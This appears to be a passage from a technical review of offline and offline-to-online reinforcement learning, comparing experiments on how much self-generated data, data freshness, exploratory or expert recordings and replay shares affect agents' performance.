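An agent trained on reversed rewards can perform well even though it has the wrong value for almost everything it does and no new interaction corrects those values. Some benchmark successes may therefore be due more to how the recordings were selected than to learning from rewards. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control, which would distinguish the two. The bias toward recorded behaviour that is easiest to continue could also work against the user, if that behaviour is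 undesirable.

### States that the recordings do not show

Pessimism deals with unrecorded actions in familiar states, but unfamiliar states remain a problem. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park and colleagues let offline agents continue training online on six tasks and measured how far their actions differed from those of expert policies. They measured this error on the training states, on held-out states from the same recordings, and on the states the agents themselves reached. In many of the tasks, the error on the states the agents reached fell during online training, while the other two errors stayed flat.

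The agents were already about as good as they would get in recorded situations, and interaction helped them in the new situations that their own behaviour produced. In the tandem experiments, by contrast, the networks misjudged actions even in recorded states. The results probably differ because Park and colleagues used IQL, a value-learning method that avoids estimating unrecorded actions when it computes targets.

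They also found that recordings of an expert with random noise added to its actions generally produced better offline agents than cleaner recordings, because the noise led the expert into more states. This supports collecting varied data, but Li and colleagues found that agents depend more on correct rewards as the data becomes more varied.

In a comparison of 7,744 training runs, the method used to turn values into a policy also made a large difference. One common method copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high values. Another adjusts the policy directly towards higher values and penalises it for straying from the recorded behaviour. The second method almost always did better. An agent may therefore perform poorly because its policy makes little use of values that were good enough.

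Park and colleagues then tried two adjustments at test time, keeping the value network frozen, so neither could correct its value estimates. The first shifts each action toward higher estimated value. The second keeps training the policy on the states it encounters, without using new rewards. These adjustments raised performance on many of eight tasks, often by a lot. The second requires the agent to act, so interaction may help partly by providing access to the right states, separately from corrective feedback.

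In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) train the policy in advance to return to good, familiar states when a small disturbance takes it somewhere unfamiliar. They add random noise to a recorded state and use a learned model to predict where the policy's action would lead from there. Training then adjusts the policy to bring the predicted state closer to the one that came next in the recording, with more weight on recorded steps that led to more valuable states.

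On one HalfCheetah dataset, Mao and colleagues compared 50,000 states visited by each trained policy with the recorded states. Policies trained with CQL and another standard method sometimes strayed into unrecorded states of very low value, while Mao and colleagues' own policy stayed almost entirely within the recorded range. The emphasis on valuable states matters because Chen and colleagues' maze agents returned to familiar places and then wandered off again. But adding noise to recorded states only produces nearby states. An agent lost on the far side of a maze needs a model that is accurate there, and the recordings may not contain enough data to train one.

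### What pessimism cannot find out

The first premise of the argument for interaction, that learners make errors where coverage is poor, still holds, and every method described here assumes it. The second premise also holds for errors about actions and states that never appear in the data. CQL lowers the robot's estimate for the north door regardless of what is behind it, and MOPO leaves the model's prediction unchanged.

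The third premise, that an uncorrected error causes a shortfall, holds only if the error changes what the agent does, and pessimism can often prevent that. Ostrovski and colleagues' agents collapsed because they acted on their overestimates. As for the fourth premise, some self-generated data may well restore performance, but so may a penalty, a more varied dataset or a better way of deriving the policy from the values, so an engineer has to compare what each option requires.

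Pessimism has a limit that no improvement in the method can remove. Imagine two buildings with identical recordings, none of which shows anyone using the north door. The door leads to the stairs in one building and straight to the exit in the other. An offline agent gets the same data in both, so it must learn the same policy. If it goes east, it earns 0.9 per run from B, which in the second building is 0.1 less than it would earn by using the door. It will never discover this, because it avoids the untried door to stay safe.

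Trying the door once would show which building the robot is in. If the two buildings are equally likely, that trial earns 0.5 on average, which is 0.4 less than going east. After that, the robot gains 0.1 per run in one building and nothing in the other, an average of 0.05, so it makes up the loss after eight more runs. This assumes that a fall ends only the current run. If a fall destroys the robot, going east every time is the better policy, even in a building where the door was the quicker way out.

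## How much self-generated data repairs the agent

The robot can learn which of the two buildings it is in from one trial, because it is uncertain about only one door. An agent that plays Atari games has a vast number of untried actions, yet under premise 4 of the argument for interaction, a modest amount of self-generated data restores its performance.

Ostrovski et al., Chen et al. and Lin et al. each trained an agent with 10% self-generated data. The agent recovered much of the lost performance in the first experiment, generally caught up in the second and stayed far behind in the third. The 10% is a share of something different in each experiment, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

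### Three meanings of 10%

In the basic tandem experiment, the offline learner never collects data. Ostrovski and colleagues changed this by letting both agents play and fill separate buffers. The active agent trained on its own buffer as usual, while its partner trained on a random mix from both. When 10% to 20% of the mix was the partner's own data, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. (Several methods for offline-to-online training, listed in *ROAD* (2026), also use a half-and-half mix.)

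The 10% here is the share of the agent's training data that it generated itself, and it doesn't limit how much the agent acts. With the usual Atari settings, an agent trains on a batch of 32 transitions after every four steps. At 10%, an average batch contains 3.2 of the agent's own transitions, but an agent that plays as much as its partner collects four between batches. Such an agent gathers more experience than it uses, and it acts enough that it could have learned the game alone.

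The experiment is better evidence of why the agent fails than of how much of its own data it needs. About 29 of the 32 transitions in each batch still came from the other agent, yet the few from the agent itself were enough to remove much of the damage, at least when drawn from a large and constantly renewed supply. This suggests that another agent's data do little harm in themselves. Ostrovski and colleagues call this a simple experiment and leave a full investigation to later work.

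Chen and colleagues compared the number of new steps with the size of the original dataset. Their full-buffer agent starts with the million steps that an active agent collected. At regular intervals during training, it acts for 2,000 steps with its current policy and adds the results to the buffer. If the interval is 20,000 training steps, it does this 50 times in a million training steps and collects 100,000 new steps, 10% of the original dataset.

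Its batches contain a smaller share of new data than that, because the old data stay in the buffer and the new data arrive gradually. If the agent samples evenly from the buffer and ends up with c new steps for each old one, the average share of its own data over the whole of training is

1 − ln(1 + c)/c

For the three schedules that Chen and colleagues tested, this gives:

| Interval | Rounds | New steps | Relative to original dataset | Average share of batches |
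|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 250 | 500,000 | 50% | 19% |
| 20,000 | 50 | 100,000 | 10% | 4.7% |
| 200,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

Less than 5% of the "10%" agent's training data was its own by Ostrovski and colleagues' measure. It still generally matched the active agent's score, and its world model made smaller errors on test episodes. The active agent needed a million steps to learn each task. The "10%" agent needs only 100,000 new steps if the dataset already exists, but 1.1 million in total if the dataset must be produced first.

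The 1% schedule was much less reliable. In several tasks, including Hopper Hop from joint readings and Walker Walk from images, performance fluctuated widely and was sometimes worse than with no new data. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance rises after each round of collection, then falls as the world model overfits to a dataset that has stopped changing. They also suggest that a few episodes unlike the rest of the data may act as noise. The experiment can't establish whether the agent received too little new data or received it too rarely, because the schedule reduced both. Collecting 200 steps in each of 50 rounds would also add 1%, and would separate the effects of amount and frequency.

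In Lin and colleagues' two-agent experiment, the agents shared a single buffer, and one of them acted in only 10% of the episodes. That agent remained far behind its partner. Its share of the steps may have been below 10%, since weak players lose early in many Atari games.

Lin and colleagues also found that the gap between the two agents narrows as the weaker one acts more often. But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that the weaker agent has recovered. When each agent acts 50% of the time, their roles are identical, so the average gap between them must be zero, even if both play worse than an agent that trains alone.

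| | Ostrovski and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the 10% is a share of | Each training batch | The original dataset | All episodes |
| The agent's own experience | About as much as its partner's | 100,000 steps | About a tenth of 200 million frames |
| Own share of an average batch | 10% | 4.7% | About 10% |
| Gap to the active agent | Much smaller | Generally closed | Still large |

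### What the adaptive rule costs

Some of Chen and colleagues' tasks needed much more new data than others, so they also tested a rule that collects data only when the agent seems to be in unfamiliar states. After every 5,000 steps of training, the current policy plays four test episodes. The program then calculates

ratio = world-model loss on the test episodes / world-model loss on stored episodes

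The agent collects another 2,000 steps if the ratio of the loss on the test episodes to the loss on stored episodes is above 1.35. For example, if the loss on stored episodes is 2.0, a test loss of 3.0 gives a ratio of 1.5 and triggers collection, while a test loss of 2.5 gives 1.25 and does not. Because the rule uses a ratio, the same threshold can work in tasks where typical losses differ.

This agent did about as well as the one on the 10% schedule, but added an average of only 5.67% to its dataset across the 31 tasks, or about 28 rounds of collection in 200 checks. The median was 3.6%, though the agent added more than 10% in five tasks. The additions ranged from 0% in two tasks to 20.31% in the image-based version of Reacher Hard, where a jointed arm has to touch a small target.

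It would be hard to predict how much self-generated data a task needs. Reacher Hard needed only 2.27% when the agent used direct readings, less than with images. Humanoid Walk needed more with readings (17.78%) than with images (3.60%).

A figure of 0% doesn't always mean the agent needed no self-generated data. One of the two tasks with 0% was Freeway, where a version of the full-buffer agent played badly while its world-model loss stayed low. A rule based on that loss cannot detect such a failure.

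Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing four values on three tasks. At 1.2, the agent collected about 10% new data but gained little from it. At 2.0, training was less stable. A threshold of 1.65 needed less data than 1.35 and did about as well, but they chose 1.35 in case other tasks were harder.

The 5.67% includes only the steps that enter the buffer, not those in the test episodes. A million steps of training include 200 checks of four test episodes each, or 800 episodes. In tasks where an episode lasts 500 agent steps, that is 400,000 steps, about seven times the 56,700 that the agent kept on average.

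Testing and collection together come to about 46% of the original dataset if its million steps are agent steps, and about 86% if they are simulator steps. The unit matters because, in the control and robot-arm tasks, the simulator repeats each action, so one agent step takes two simulator steps.

A check also uses 4 × 500 = 2,000 steps, as many as the round of collection it may trigger. An agent that stored its test episodes would get 400,000 steps of self-generated data with no further interaction.

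The fixed 10% schedule needs no checks, so it uses 100,000 steps in total. The adaptive rule collects 56,700 steps on average, and the 43,300-step difference is enough for 21 checks, not 200. Unless each round were longer, 21 checks would let the agent collect at most 42,000 steps, which is less than that average.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule requires test episodes. They suggest checking less often and hope for a measure that needs no interaction. In a simulator, the extra episodes are easy to run, and researchers usually run some anyway to track progress. On a physical robot, a test episode takes as long and risks as much damage as any other episode.

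Their code also had every full-buffer agent act throughout training and discarded the resulting data, which kept its step count comparable with the active agent's. These extra steps made plotting easier, and anyone applying the method could leave them out.

### The curse of diversity

Lin and colleagues' groups of ten agents are ensembles, which researchers use because several different policies should explore more widely than one. But each agent in these groups generates only a tenth of the data it trains on, and that share shrinks as a group grows. Lin and colleagues called the resulting loss of performance the curse of diversity.

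The two-agent experiment falls between training alone and training in an ensemble. An agent that trains alone is equivalent to four identical agents that each produce a quarter of the data. Replacing one of them with a different agent gives the two-agent setup, in which the new agent acts in 25% of episodes and the original acts in the rest. Making all four different gives an ordinary ensemble.

Voting had helped to hide the problem. When an ensemble is used, its members often vote on each action, and the majority can play well even if the individual members do not. Earlier papers often reported only the voting ensemble's score. In most of the Atari games where the voting ensemble beat a single agent, its individual members did much worse than that agent. Most of the benefit in those games therefore came from voting, which has little to do with exploration.

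Using fewer members or having all members share network layers improves individual members' performance, but it also makes their policies more alike, so voting adds less. Changing the acting member at every step instead of every episode did not help, presumably because each member still produces a tenth of the data.

Lin and colleagues also tried raising the share of a member's own data in its batches without having it act more. Each member trained half the time on batches drawn only from its own transitions and half the time on batches drawn from the whole buffer. In an ensemble of ten, a member's own data therefore made up 55% of its training data on average. The members still did no better relative to a single agent, although a 50% share had been enough to close the gap in Ostrovski and colleagues' experiment.

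Changing the network worked better. In Lin and colleagues' method, CERL, each member's network also learns to predict the values of every other member's policy. These extra predictions are not used to choose actions, but learning them pushes the network towards features that are useful for judging many kinds of behaviour. On a simulated humanoid with a small buffer, CERL reduced the gap between a member and a single agent from about 3,000 points to about 500. Each member still generated only a tenth of the data, so better features can partly make up for a lack of self-generated data. The results from tandem agents that shared layers with their active partners also suggest this.

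### Why the results differ

A 50% share of self-generated data worked for Ostrovski and colleagues but not for Lin and colleagues, possibly because Lin and colleagues' agents collected less data of their own for each batch. At 50%, Ostrovski and colleagues' agent trains on 16 of its own transitions per batch. If it collects four between batches, it uses each one about four times. A member of Lin and colleagues' ensemble with a 55% share trains on 17.6 of its own transitions per batch but collects only 0.4, a tenth as many, so it uses each one about 44 times.

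Lin and colleagues' test therefore counts against the idea that only the share of self-generated data in the batch matters. It doesn't prove that the amount of experience matters instead, because the experiments also differ in other ways. For example, Ostrovski and colleagues' agent had one partner, while the ensemble member had nine. A direct test would keep separate buffers and a 50% share but let the second agent act only a tenth as often. None of the three papers reports such a test.

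The amount of self-generated data alone cannot explain why Chen and colleagues' agent recovered. Lin and colleagues' agent produced about 20 million frames, or about five million decisions at four frames each. Chen and colleagues' agent needed at most 100,000 decisions, a fiftieth as many. The tasks differ in difficulty, but the algorithms probably matter too. DreamerV3 trains on 512 stored steps for each step in the environment, compared with eight in the Atari experiments. It also uses a world model, so if an agent falls over once and the model learns from it, the policy can practise avoiding the fall in thousands of simulated runs. A Double-DQN update changes the estimate for one recorded action and affects others only through generalisation.

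Chen and colleagues' agent also had the complete history of another agent's training, while the Atari agents sampled from a buffer that kept only the latest million transitions. No experiment has separated these explanations by running the two-agent design with a world model or by giving Double-DQN a complete history and a small amount of new data.

Another candidate is freshness, meaning how recently the current policy produced the data. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested this in a different system, a language model that learned to give shorter answers by training on its own correct ones. One version wrote new answers at every training step. The other wrote enough for 50 steps at once, trained on them, and repeated this seven times. Both trained only on self-generated data and used the same number of questions. The first version quickly learned to answer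 briefly and stayed accurate. The second shortened its answers only modestly, and its performance fell substantially.

Older data also tended to be worse in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026), where groups of language models trained on data from several rounds earlier. On two benchmarks, performance fell as the delay grew. An exception was a method whose training collapsed midway, which left its older data better than its newer data. Mixing data from different stages generally helped, which suggests that variety is useful in itself.

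World models can become outdated in a similar way. An improving policy reaches new states and tries new actions, so *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) keeps updating its world model while the policy trains. *ObsSpec* (2026) measures the effect of stopping such updates in a model that predicts the output of software tools used by a language-model agent. A copy frozen at step 100 was 4.8 percentage points less accurate than an updated copy at step 200, and 9.1 points less accurate at step 500. The updated copy also trained on more data, so newer data may not explain the whole gap. These figures measure prediction accuracy, not the agent's performance, and an agent can often tolerate some prediction errors.

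Stale data might explain why Chen and colleagues' 1% schedule was unstable, since that agent went 200,000 steps between rounds. It is a poor explanation for the gap in Lin and colleagues' experiments, where the agents acted in randomly chosen episodes throughout training, so each kept producing new data, but too little of it.

Old data also takes up space in the batch that fresh data could fill. *FlashSAC* (2026), which presents a faster version of SAC for robot control, reports that enlarging the buffer helped up to a size of ten million transitions. At 50 million, learning slowed because the agent sampled recent experience less often, although its final performance could be slightly better. The agent had generated all of this data itself, but much of it came from policies far older than its current one.

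### Data from similar policies

If an agent's own old data can be out of date, another agent's data might also be close enough to be useful. *SAPG* and a later paper by Shitanda and colleagues examine this in groups where one policy, the leader, learns from its own data and from that of several followers. Training corrects for the difference by giving each of a follower's actions the weight

w = probability that the leader would take the action / probability that the follower would take it

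If the policies are identical, every weight is 1 and all the data count fully. If they differ a lot, a few actions get most of the weight. A common measure of how much data this effectively leaves is the effective sample size, 1/Σw̃², where the weights w̃ are scaled to sum to 1. Four transitions with equal weights have an effective size of 4. If one has 97% of the weight and the others have 1% each, the effective size is only 1.06.

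*SAPG* (2024) tested how much of a leader agent's training data should come from its followers. In the standard version, the leader trains on equal amounts of its own data and its followers' data. When it trained on all of the followers' data instead, it had more data in total, but its own data made up a smaller share. It performed significantly worse on two tasks with simulated robot hands and marginally worse on two others. Limiting the followers' data began to help once the leader was performing fairly well.

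Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, changed the followers instead of the proportions. They penalised followers for moving too far from the leader and added a reward that keeps them from all doing the same thing. They prove that the weights differ from 1 by at most √(2·KL) on average, where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two policies are. With a KL of 0.02, for example, the average difference is at most 0.2. The leader learned faster and performed better in the end than in SAPG on several robot tasks.

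This makes the percentage of self-generated data a rough stand-in for how well the data match the current policy's behavior. A leader surrounded by similar followers might need little data of its own, while a tandem agent whose preferences differ from its partner's in most states needs more. The connection to the Atari experiments is a conjecture, though, because the formula for the weights applies to a different family of algorithms from Double-DQN.

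### Recent experiments that vary the share

The percentages from the three original experiments would be easier to interpret if more researchers varied the share of self-generated data while keeping the total fixed. Attarian, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering*, did this with a pretrained robot policy on eleven simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. They left the policy's parameters unchanged and trained a separate network, a critic, to steer its choice of actions. For each task, they trained the critic on 1,500 recordings of successes and failures, taken entirely from the policy itself, entirely from a different policy, or half from each.

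Attarian and colleagues found that the half-and-half mix worked as well as the policy's own data or slightly better. Using none of the policy's own data was only slightly worse, and still better than training the policy further on 500 of its own successful attempts. In their experiments, whether the recordings included failures mattered more than which policy had produced them.

This is far from the collapse of the tandem agents, probably because the steered policy cannot move far from its original behaviour. The recordings also came from the policy before steering, so they could not contain the results of the critic's mistakes. The experiment therefore measures the value of relevant data more than that of corrective feedback.

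*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) found mixed results with a language-model agent that improves a game-playing program by studying replays of matches. The table gives the program's final rank among its competitors:

| Game | Replays of its own matches | Replays of other players' matches |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle | 26 | 15 |
| Pacman | 1 | 1 |
| AntWar | 5 | 19 |

In Miracle, the agent stopped improving when it studied its own replays, and other players' matches may have shown it strategies that it would not have tried. In AntWar, it did much better with its own replays. But even when it studied other players' matches, the agent could test its program against all the competitors up to 16 times. It always had some information about how well its program played, so even the right-hand column does not describe an offline agent.

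## Which data to add, and what to do with the old data

The game-playing program learned more from other players' matches than from its own in Miracle, but the reverse was true in AntWar, so an agent's own data is not always the best to add. Experts, beginners and programs built to explore can also supply recordings, often more easily than the agent in training.

### Experts, beginners and explorers

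To compare kinds of data, Chen and colleagues split active agents' buffers in half at 500,000 steps. They called the first half "suboptimal" and the second half, which consists mainly of high-scoring runs, "expert." They built a third dataset of the same size by sampling evenly from the whole buffer, then trained an offline agent on each of the three.

The agent with only expert data generally did worst. Its world model had a large error on test episodes, and the error tended to grow during training. The mixed data generally worked better than either half. An exception was the point-mass maze, where the active agent had solved the task before the halfway point and then kept repeating the same routes. Replacing some of the early data with those repetitions made the dataset narrower, and late in training the agent with mixed data fell behind the agent with suboptimal data.

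Chen and colleagues advise anyone collecting expert demonstrations to collect exploratory data as well. Their test supports this advice less strongly than it appears to, because the "expert" data came from the later part of one agent's training, and the offline agents had no pessimism to keep them close to the expert's behavior.

Expert data can be enough for an agent that stays close to it. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) point out in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* that cloning often does very well on the standard benchmarks because the recordings come from agents that were learning the same task used in the test. Dreamer 4 learned from human play alone. But a few perfect demonstrations may not be enough. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained policies on four datasets in which every recording is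 a complete success, with a score of 1.

| Task | Recordings | Cal-QL | ReBRAC | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a pen in a robot hand | 846 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Open a door | 82 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Move an object to a target | 36 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Complete a set of kitchen tasks | 19 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

Most of these datasets are tiny, so the table can't settle whether the policies needed to see mistakes or just more successes.

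Exploratory data come from an agent that earns a reward for going where its predictions are uncertain. Chen and colleagues used

r = w_task · r_task + w_expl · r_disag

where r_disag measures how much several learned models disagree about what will happen next, and the two weights sum to 1. The active agent trained two policies in one world model. One maximised this reward and collected all the data, and the other learned the task but acted only in tests.

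The offline agents did surprisingly well with data from pure exploration (w_task = 0). Full-buffer agents generally beat the active agent whose data they used, and in some tasks they matched an ordinary online agent. Tandem agents mostly matched their partners. However, this comparison is easier for the offline agents than the earlier ones, because the active agent's task policy no longer chose the data either, so it could benefit from corrective feedback only indirectly, through the shared world model.

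Pure exploration data led to much worse performance than task-directed data on two hard tasks, Quadruped Run from images and Pick-Place from direct readings. The full-buffer agent also did poorly with exploration data in the image version of Reacher Hard, where rewards are rare. Most of the recorded movements had nothing to do with the target, so the agent probably had little to learn from.

Adding some task reward kept the exploration closer to the goal. In the three tasks where Chen and colleagues compared weights, the best exploration weight, w_expl, was 0.5 for Quadruped Run and 0.9 for both the maze and Pick-Place. The two rewards can differ in size, so exploration doesn't necessarily dominate at a weight of 0.9. If a typical step earns a task reward of 1 and a disagreement reward of 0.1, they contribute 0.1 and 0.09 after weighting. An engineer therefore needs to check the reward scales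 before using the same weight on another task.

Yarats and colleagues had already tested exploratory data without a world model. They collected a million steps with each of nine exploration methods, one of them purely random, using no task reward. They then labelled each step with the reward it would have earned in a given task and trained offline agents on the labelled data. TD3, an ordinary off-policy algorithm with no pessimism, usually beat three algorithms designed for offline use. This is probably because varied data reduce how much the network has to extrapolate, and because an algorithm that stays close to recorded behaviour gains little when that behaviour wasn't aimed at the task.

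One exploratory dataset also served several tasks. TD3 used the same data to nearly solve standing and walking with a simulated walker, though running stayed well short of optimal. Across four tasks, TD3 performed an average of 106% better with exploratory data than with data from an agent trained only to stand. The standing agent had never attempted three of these tasks, so the figure mostly measures transfer to new goals. Its data worked well for standing.

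More exploration was not always better. When a robot arm had to reach a target, random movements produced more useful data than any deliberate exploration method. The deliberate methods drove the arm outside its workspace, where there was no reward, while random movements kept the hand near its starting point.

### Broad data and close data

How well a dataset covers a policy depends on which states the policy will reach and which actions it will take. The dataset can provide coverage by including some data about nearly everything or a lot of data about what that policy does.

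Suppose a floor is divided into 10,000 cells and the dataset holds a million steps. If the steps are spread evenly, each cell gets 100 visits. If they are all on a route of 200 cells, each cell on the route gets 5,000 visits and the other cells get none. The concentrated dataset therefore has 50 times as much data per cell for a policy that keeps to the route, but it is useless for a policy that leaves it.

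Broad data can replace data close to the agent's own behaviour when the space is small enough to cover. This fits the results for the maze and for Cartpole, a task in which a cart swings up a pole. On Cartpole, Yarats and colleagues roughly matched online training using exploratory data. The amount of data needed grows quickly as a body gains joints. An arm with seven joints, each with ten distinguishable positions, has ten million configurations, so a million steps can visit at most a tenth of them. Both groups of researchers fell short with exploratory data on running tasks, where good behaviour occupies a small part of a large space and aimless movement rarely reaches it.

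Data close to a policy's own behavior can replace broader data when the policy will not change much more, as with the robot policies that Attarian and colleagues steered with a critic. But such data become outdated as the policy changes, and they are of little use if the goal changes. An expert's recordings stay close to the expert's own behavior, so a learner whose policy differs slightly can reach situations they don't cover within a few steps. This may be why the expert half of the buffer worked so badly for Chen and colleagues' agents.

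### Why performance drops at the switch

In offline-to-online training, an agent learns first from a fixed dataset and then from interaction, so it can use both a broad or expert dataset and data close to its own behavior. Yet performance often falls sharply in the first online steps, sometimes below the level it reached offline.

Pessimism is one cause. Suppose action A is worth 1.0 and action B 0.2, but pessimistic training has lowered their estimates to −1 and −1.5. The offline agent still correctly prefers A, because the estimates are in the right order even though both are too low. Online, it happens to try B first, and with a step size of 1 the estimate for B rises to its true value of 0.2. B now looks better than A, whose estimate is still −1, so the agent switches to the worse action and stays with it until it tries A again.

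A second cause is the change in training data. If the agent trains only on new experience, its estimates for the old data can drift. Li and colleagues measured the loss on the old data (the gap between estimates and targets) during online training. In a representative case where the pretrained policy was poor, the loss passed 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps and the estimates diverged. Where the policy was good, the loss peaked near 100 and the estimates stayed under control. Keeping the old data in the batches prevented these increases and the divergence, but the agent then fitted its new data less closely.

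Adding an exploration bonus at the switch to online training can also cause a drop in performance. In *Planning to Go Out-of-Distribution in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, McInroe, Jelley and colleagues (2024) pretrained agents on the true rewards, then added bonuses of different sizes for reaching unfamiliar states. Small bonuses had little effect, but large ones made the agents quickly lose what they had learned offline, because their value estimates now had to fit a different reward.

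Three well-known methods respond to the drop in different ways:

- Cal-QL calibrates the values before the switch. It is a version of CQL that stops pushing an estimate down once it reaches the return of a reference policy, usually the recorded behaviour. In the example, A's estimate would stay near 1.0 and B could not overtake it.
- RLPD skips pretraining. It starts online training with a fresh network and fills half of every batch with old data and half with new.
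- WSRL keeps the pretrained networks and drops the dataset. The pretrained policy first acts for a few thousand steps without learning, so that online training starts from a stock of the policy's own data.

Each of these methods works well on some tasks and badly on others. WSRL did much better than RLPD on a large maze for a four-legged robot, but much worse on the object-moving task in the table above. Li and colleagues set out to explain why the ranking changes between tasks.

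### A rule for what to keep

Their rule compares the average return of the recorded runs with the return of the pretrained policy. If the policy is clearly better than the data, online training should stay close to the policy, through either a warm-up like WSRL's or continued pessimism. If the data are clearly better, training should keep replaying them, perhaps with a freshly initialised network. If the two are about equal, the choice between these approaches should matter little.

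The rule fits both examples. In the maze, about 10% of the recorded runs reached the goal, but policies trained on them succeeded 25% of the time with Cal-QL and 35% with ReBRAC. In the object-moving task, all 36 recordings were successful, but the pretrained policies almost never succeeded.

Li and colleagues tested it on 21 datasets with three ways of pretraining, 63 cases in all, with ten random seeds each and 500,000 online steps. In each case they compared the better of two policy-centred methods with the better of two data-centred ones:

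| Better approach in the end | Policy better than data | About equal | Data better than policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the policy | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Keep the data | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The rule predicted the result correctly in 45 cases and predicted the opposite in three. Always protecting the policy would have been right in 27 cases and always keeping the data in 25, so comparing the two returns predicts better than either fixed choice. The rule failed mainly when the two returns were about equal, where it was right in two of eight cases, but in six of those eight the methods' scores differed by less than 0.1.

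Li and colleagues set the margin for "about equal" at 0.05, on a scale where 1 is roughly expert level. With no margin, the rule would have been right in 46 cases and backwards in five. With a margin of 0.1, it would have been right in only 37.

The rule has two practical limits. Measuring the policy's return takes interaction, though far less than training does. Also, the 45 correct predictions are for the better method in each pair, chosen after the results were known, but an engineer has to choose a method in advance.

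The rule also doesn't account for how broad the data's coverage is. Exploratory recordings earn almost no reward, so almost any working policy outperforms them, which under the rule means protecting the policy. But these recordings may be what is needed to train a value function or world model. Li and colleagues mention coverage as a secondary factor that a fuller theory should include.

### How much old data to replay

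An engineer who keeps the old data still has to choose its share of each batch. *ROAD* tests fixed shares on 24 datasets, with pretraining by IQL, and the results show why no single number has won. These are four of them, scored so that an expert gets about 100 on the two locomotion tasks:

| Dataset | No old data | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mediocre behaviour | 69.6 | 73.5 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
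| HalfCheetah, expert behaviour | 78.3 | 94.2 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Hopper, expert behaviour | 71.3 | 72.7 | 57.8 | 54.1 |
| Kitchen, complete demonstrations | 10.0 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 41.9 |

In HalfCheetah, the best share of old recordings was larger when the recordings were better. In Hopper, the best share for expert recordings was only 10%, so data quality alone does not determine the best share. In the kitchen environment, the big difference was between using some old data and using none.

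The method that the paper proposes learns the share during training. It treats 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% as the arms of a bandit, keeps one share for a period such as an episode, and then scores it with

R = Δ_old − κ·Δ_new

Δ_old is the estimated value of the actions the current policy would take in the old states, minus the estimated value of the recorded actions. It serves as a proxy for real improvement, because old data is plentiful and the estimates in those states should therefore be reliable. Δ_new is the same difference in newly visited states. Early in online training, a large Δ_new usually means the network overestimates the value of untried actions. The next share is the one with the highest total after a bonus for shares seldom used in training is added to each share's average score over recent periods.

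Suppose one share gives Δ_old = 0.3 and Δ_new = 0.1, and another gives Δ_old = 0.5 and Δ_new = 0.6. With κ = 1, their scores are 0.2 and −0.1. The method selects the first share even though the estimated improvement is larger for the second, because most of that larger estimate may be overestimation.

*ROAD* reports that this method averaged 72.0, compared with 62.2 for the best single fixed share, and came first on 21 of the 24 datasets. Picking the best fixed share for each dataset in hindsight would average 66.4, so changing the share during training seems to help in itself. Changing it at random averaged only 58.5. However, each dataset had only four seeds, and more than half of the advantage over the hindsight choice comes from five Hopper datasets, where scores often vary widely between runs.

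The score R relies on the network's own estimates rather than on a measurement of how well the agent plays. It assumes that the old data are plentiful enough to keep those estimates accurate. According to the paper, R may become unreliable when the dataset is narrow.

### Choosing where to act

If interaction is limited, an agent could collect new data where it would learn the most. *Active Reinforcement Learning Strategies for Offline Policy Improvement* (2024) proposes collecting new runs in regions where a learned representation of the states indicates high uncertainty. *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an idealised version, in which a statistical model called a Gaussian process provides exact uncertainties. Real agents approximate these by training several networks and measuring how much their outputs differ.

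That approximation is less reliable than it sounds, because the result depends on which networks are used. McInroe and colleagues ranked the same 2,500 expert steps by uncertainty twice, once with several value networks and once with several transition models, which predict the next state. In HalfCheetah the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.55. In Hopper the correlation was −0.57, so steps with high uncertainty under one set of networks tended to have low uncertainty under the other.

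Their own method, PTGOOD, uses a different signal, namely how unlike the old dataset a state and action are. Before each real step, it plans as follows:

1. It samples several actions from the current policy and adds a little random noise to each.
2. A learned model predicts where each action leads, and the sampling repeats from there for several steps, which produces a tree of possible futures.
3. Every state and action in the tree gets a score for unfamiliarity.
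4. The agent takes the first action of the branch with the highest total.

The rewards stay the same, so the bonus problem does not arise. The amount of noise sets the balance between closeness and breadth. Too little noise reduces exploration and lowers the agent's scores slightly, while too much makes exploration close to random and lowers scores a lot.

McInroe and colleagues gave each agent exactly 50,000 online steps on seven datasets of random or mediocre behaviour. PTGOOD had the highest average score on all seven, and its lead was significant on five. With a simulated humanoid, it scored 15,050 points, compared with 11,706 for an agent that simply followed its current policy. That simple agent performed well throughout and sometimes beat more elaborate exploration methods. Another agent skipped pretraining but kept the old data in its buffer, and it scored 78% to 106% as much as the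 simple agent. On these datasets, pretraining added fairly little to the benefit of keeping the old data.

Cal-QL did very badly in this comparison, scoring 381 points on the humanoid. McInroe and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to stay near the recorded behaviour, which they had chosen to be poor. That probably explains part of the result, but Cal-QL also lacked a world model, which PTGOOD and the simple agent both had. Another method without a world model, which also limits how far the policy moves, beat the simple agent on two of the seven datasets.

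The 50,000 steps do not include the steps used for tuning. The best amount of noise differed between tasks, and McInroe and colleagues found it by trying several values in full runs. Testing five values this way would take 250,000 steps.

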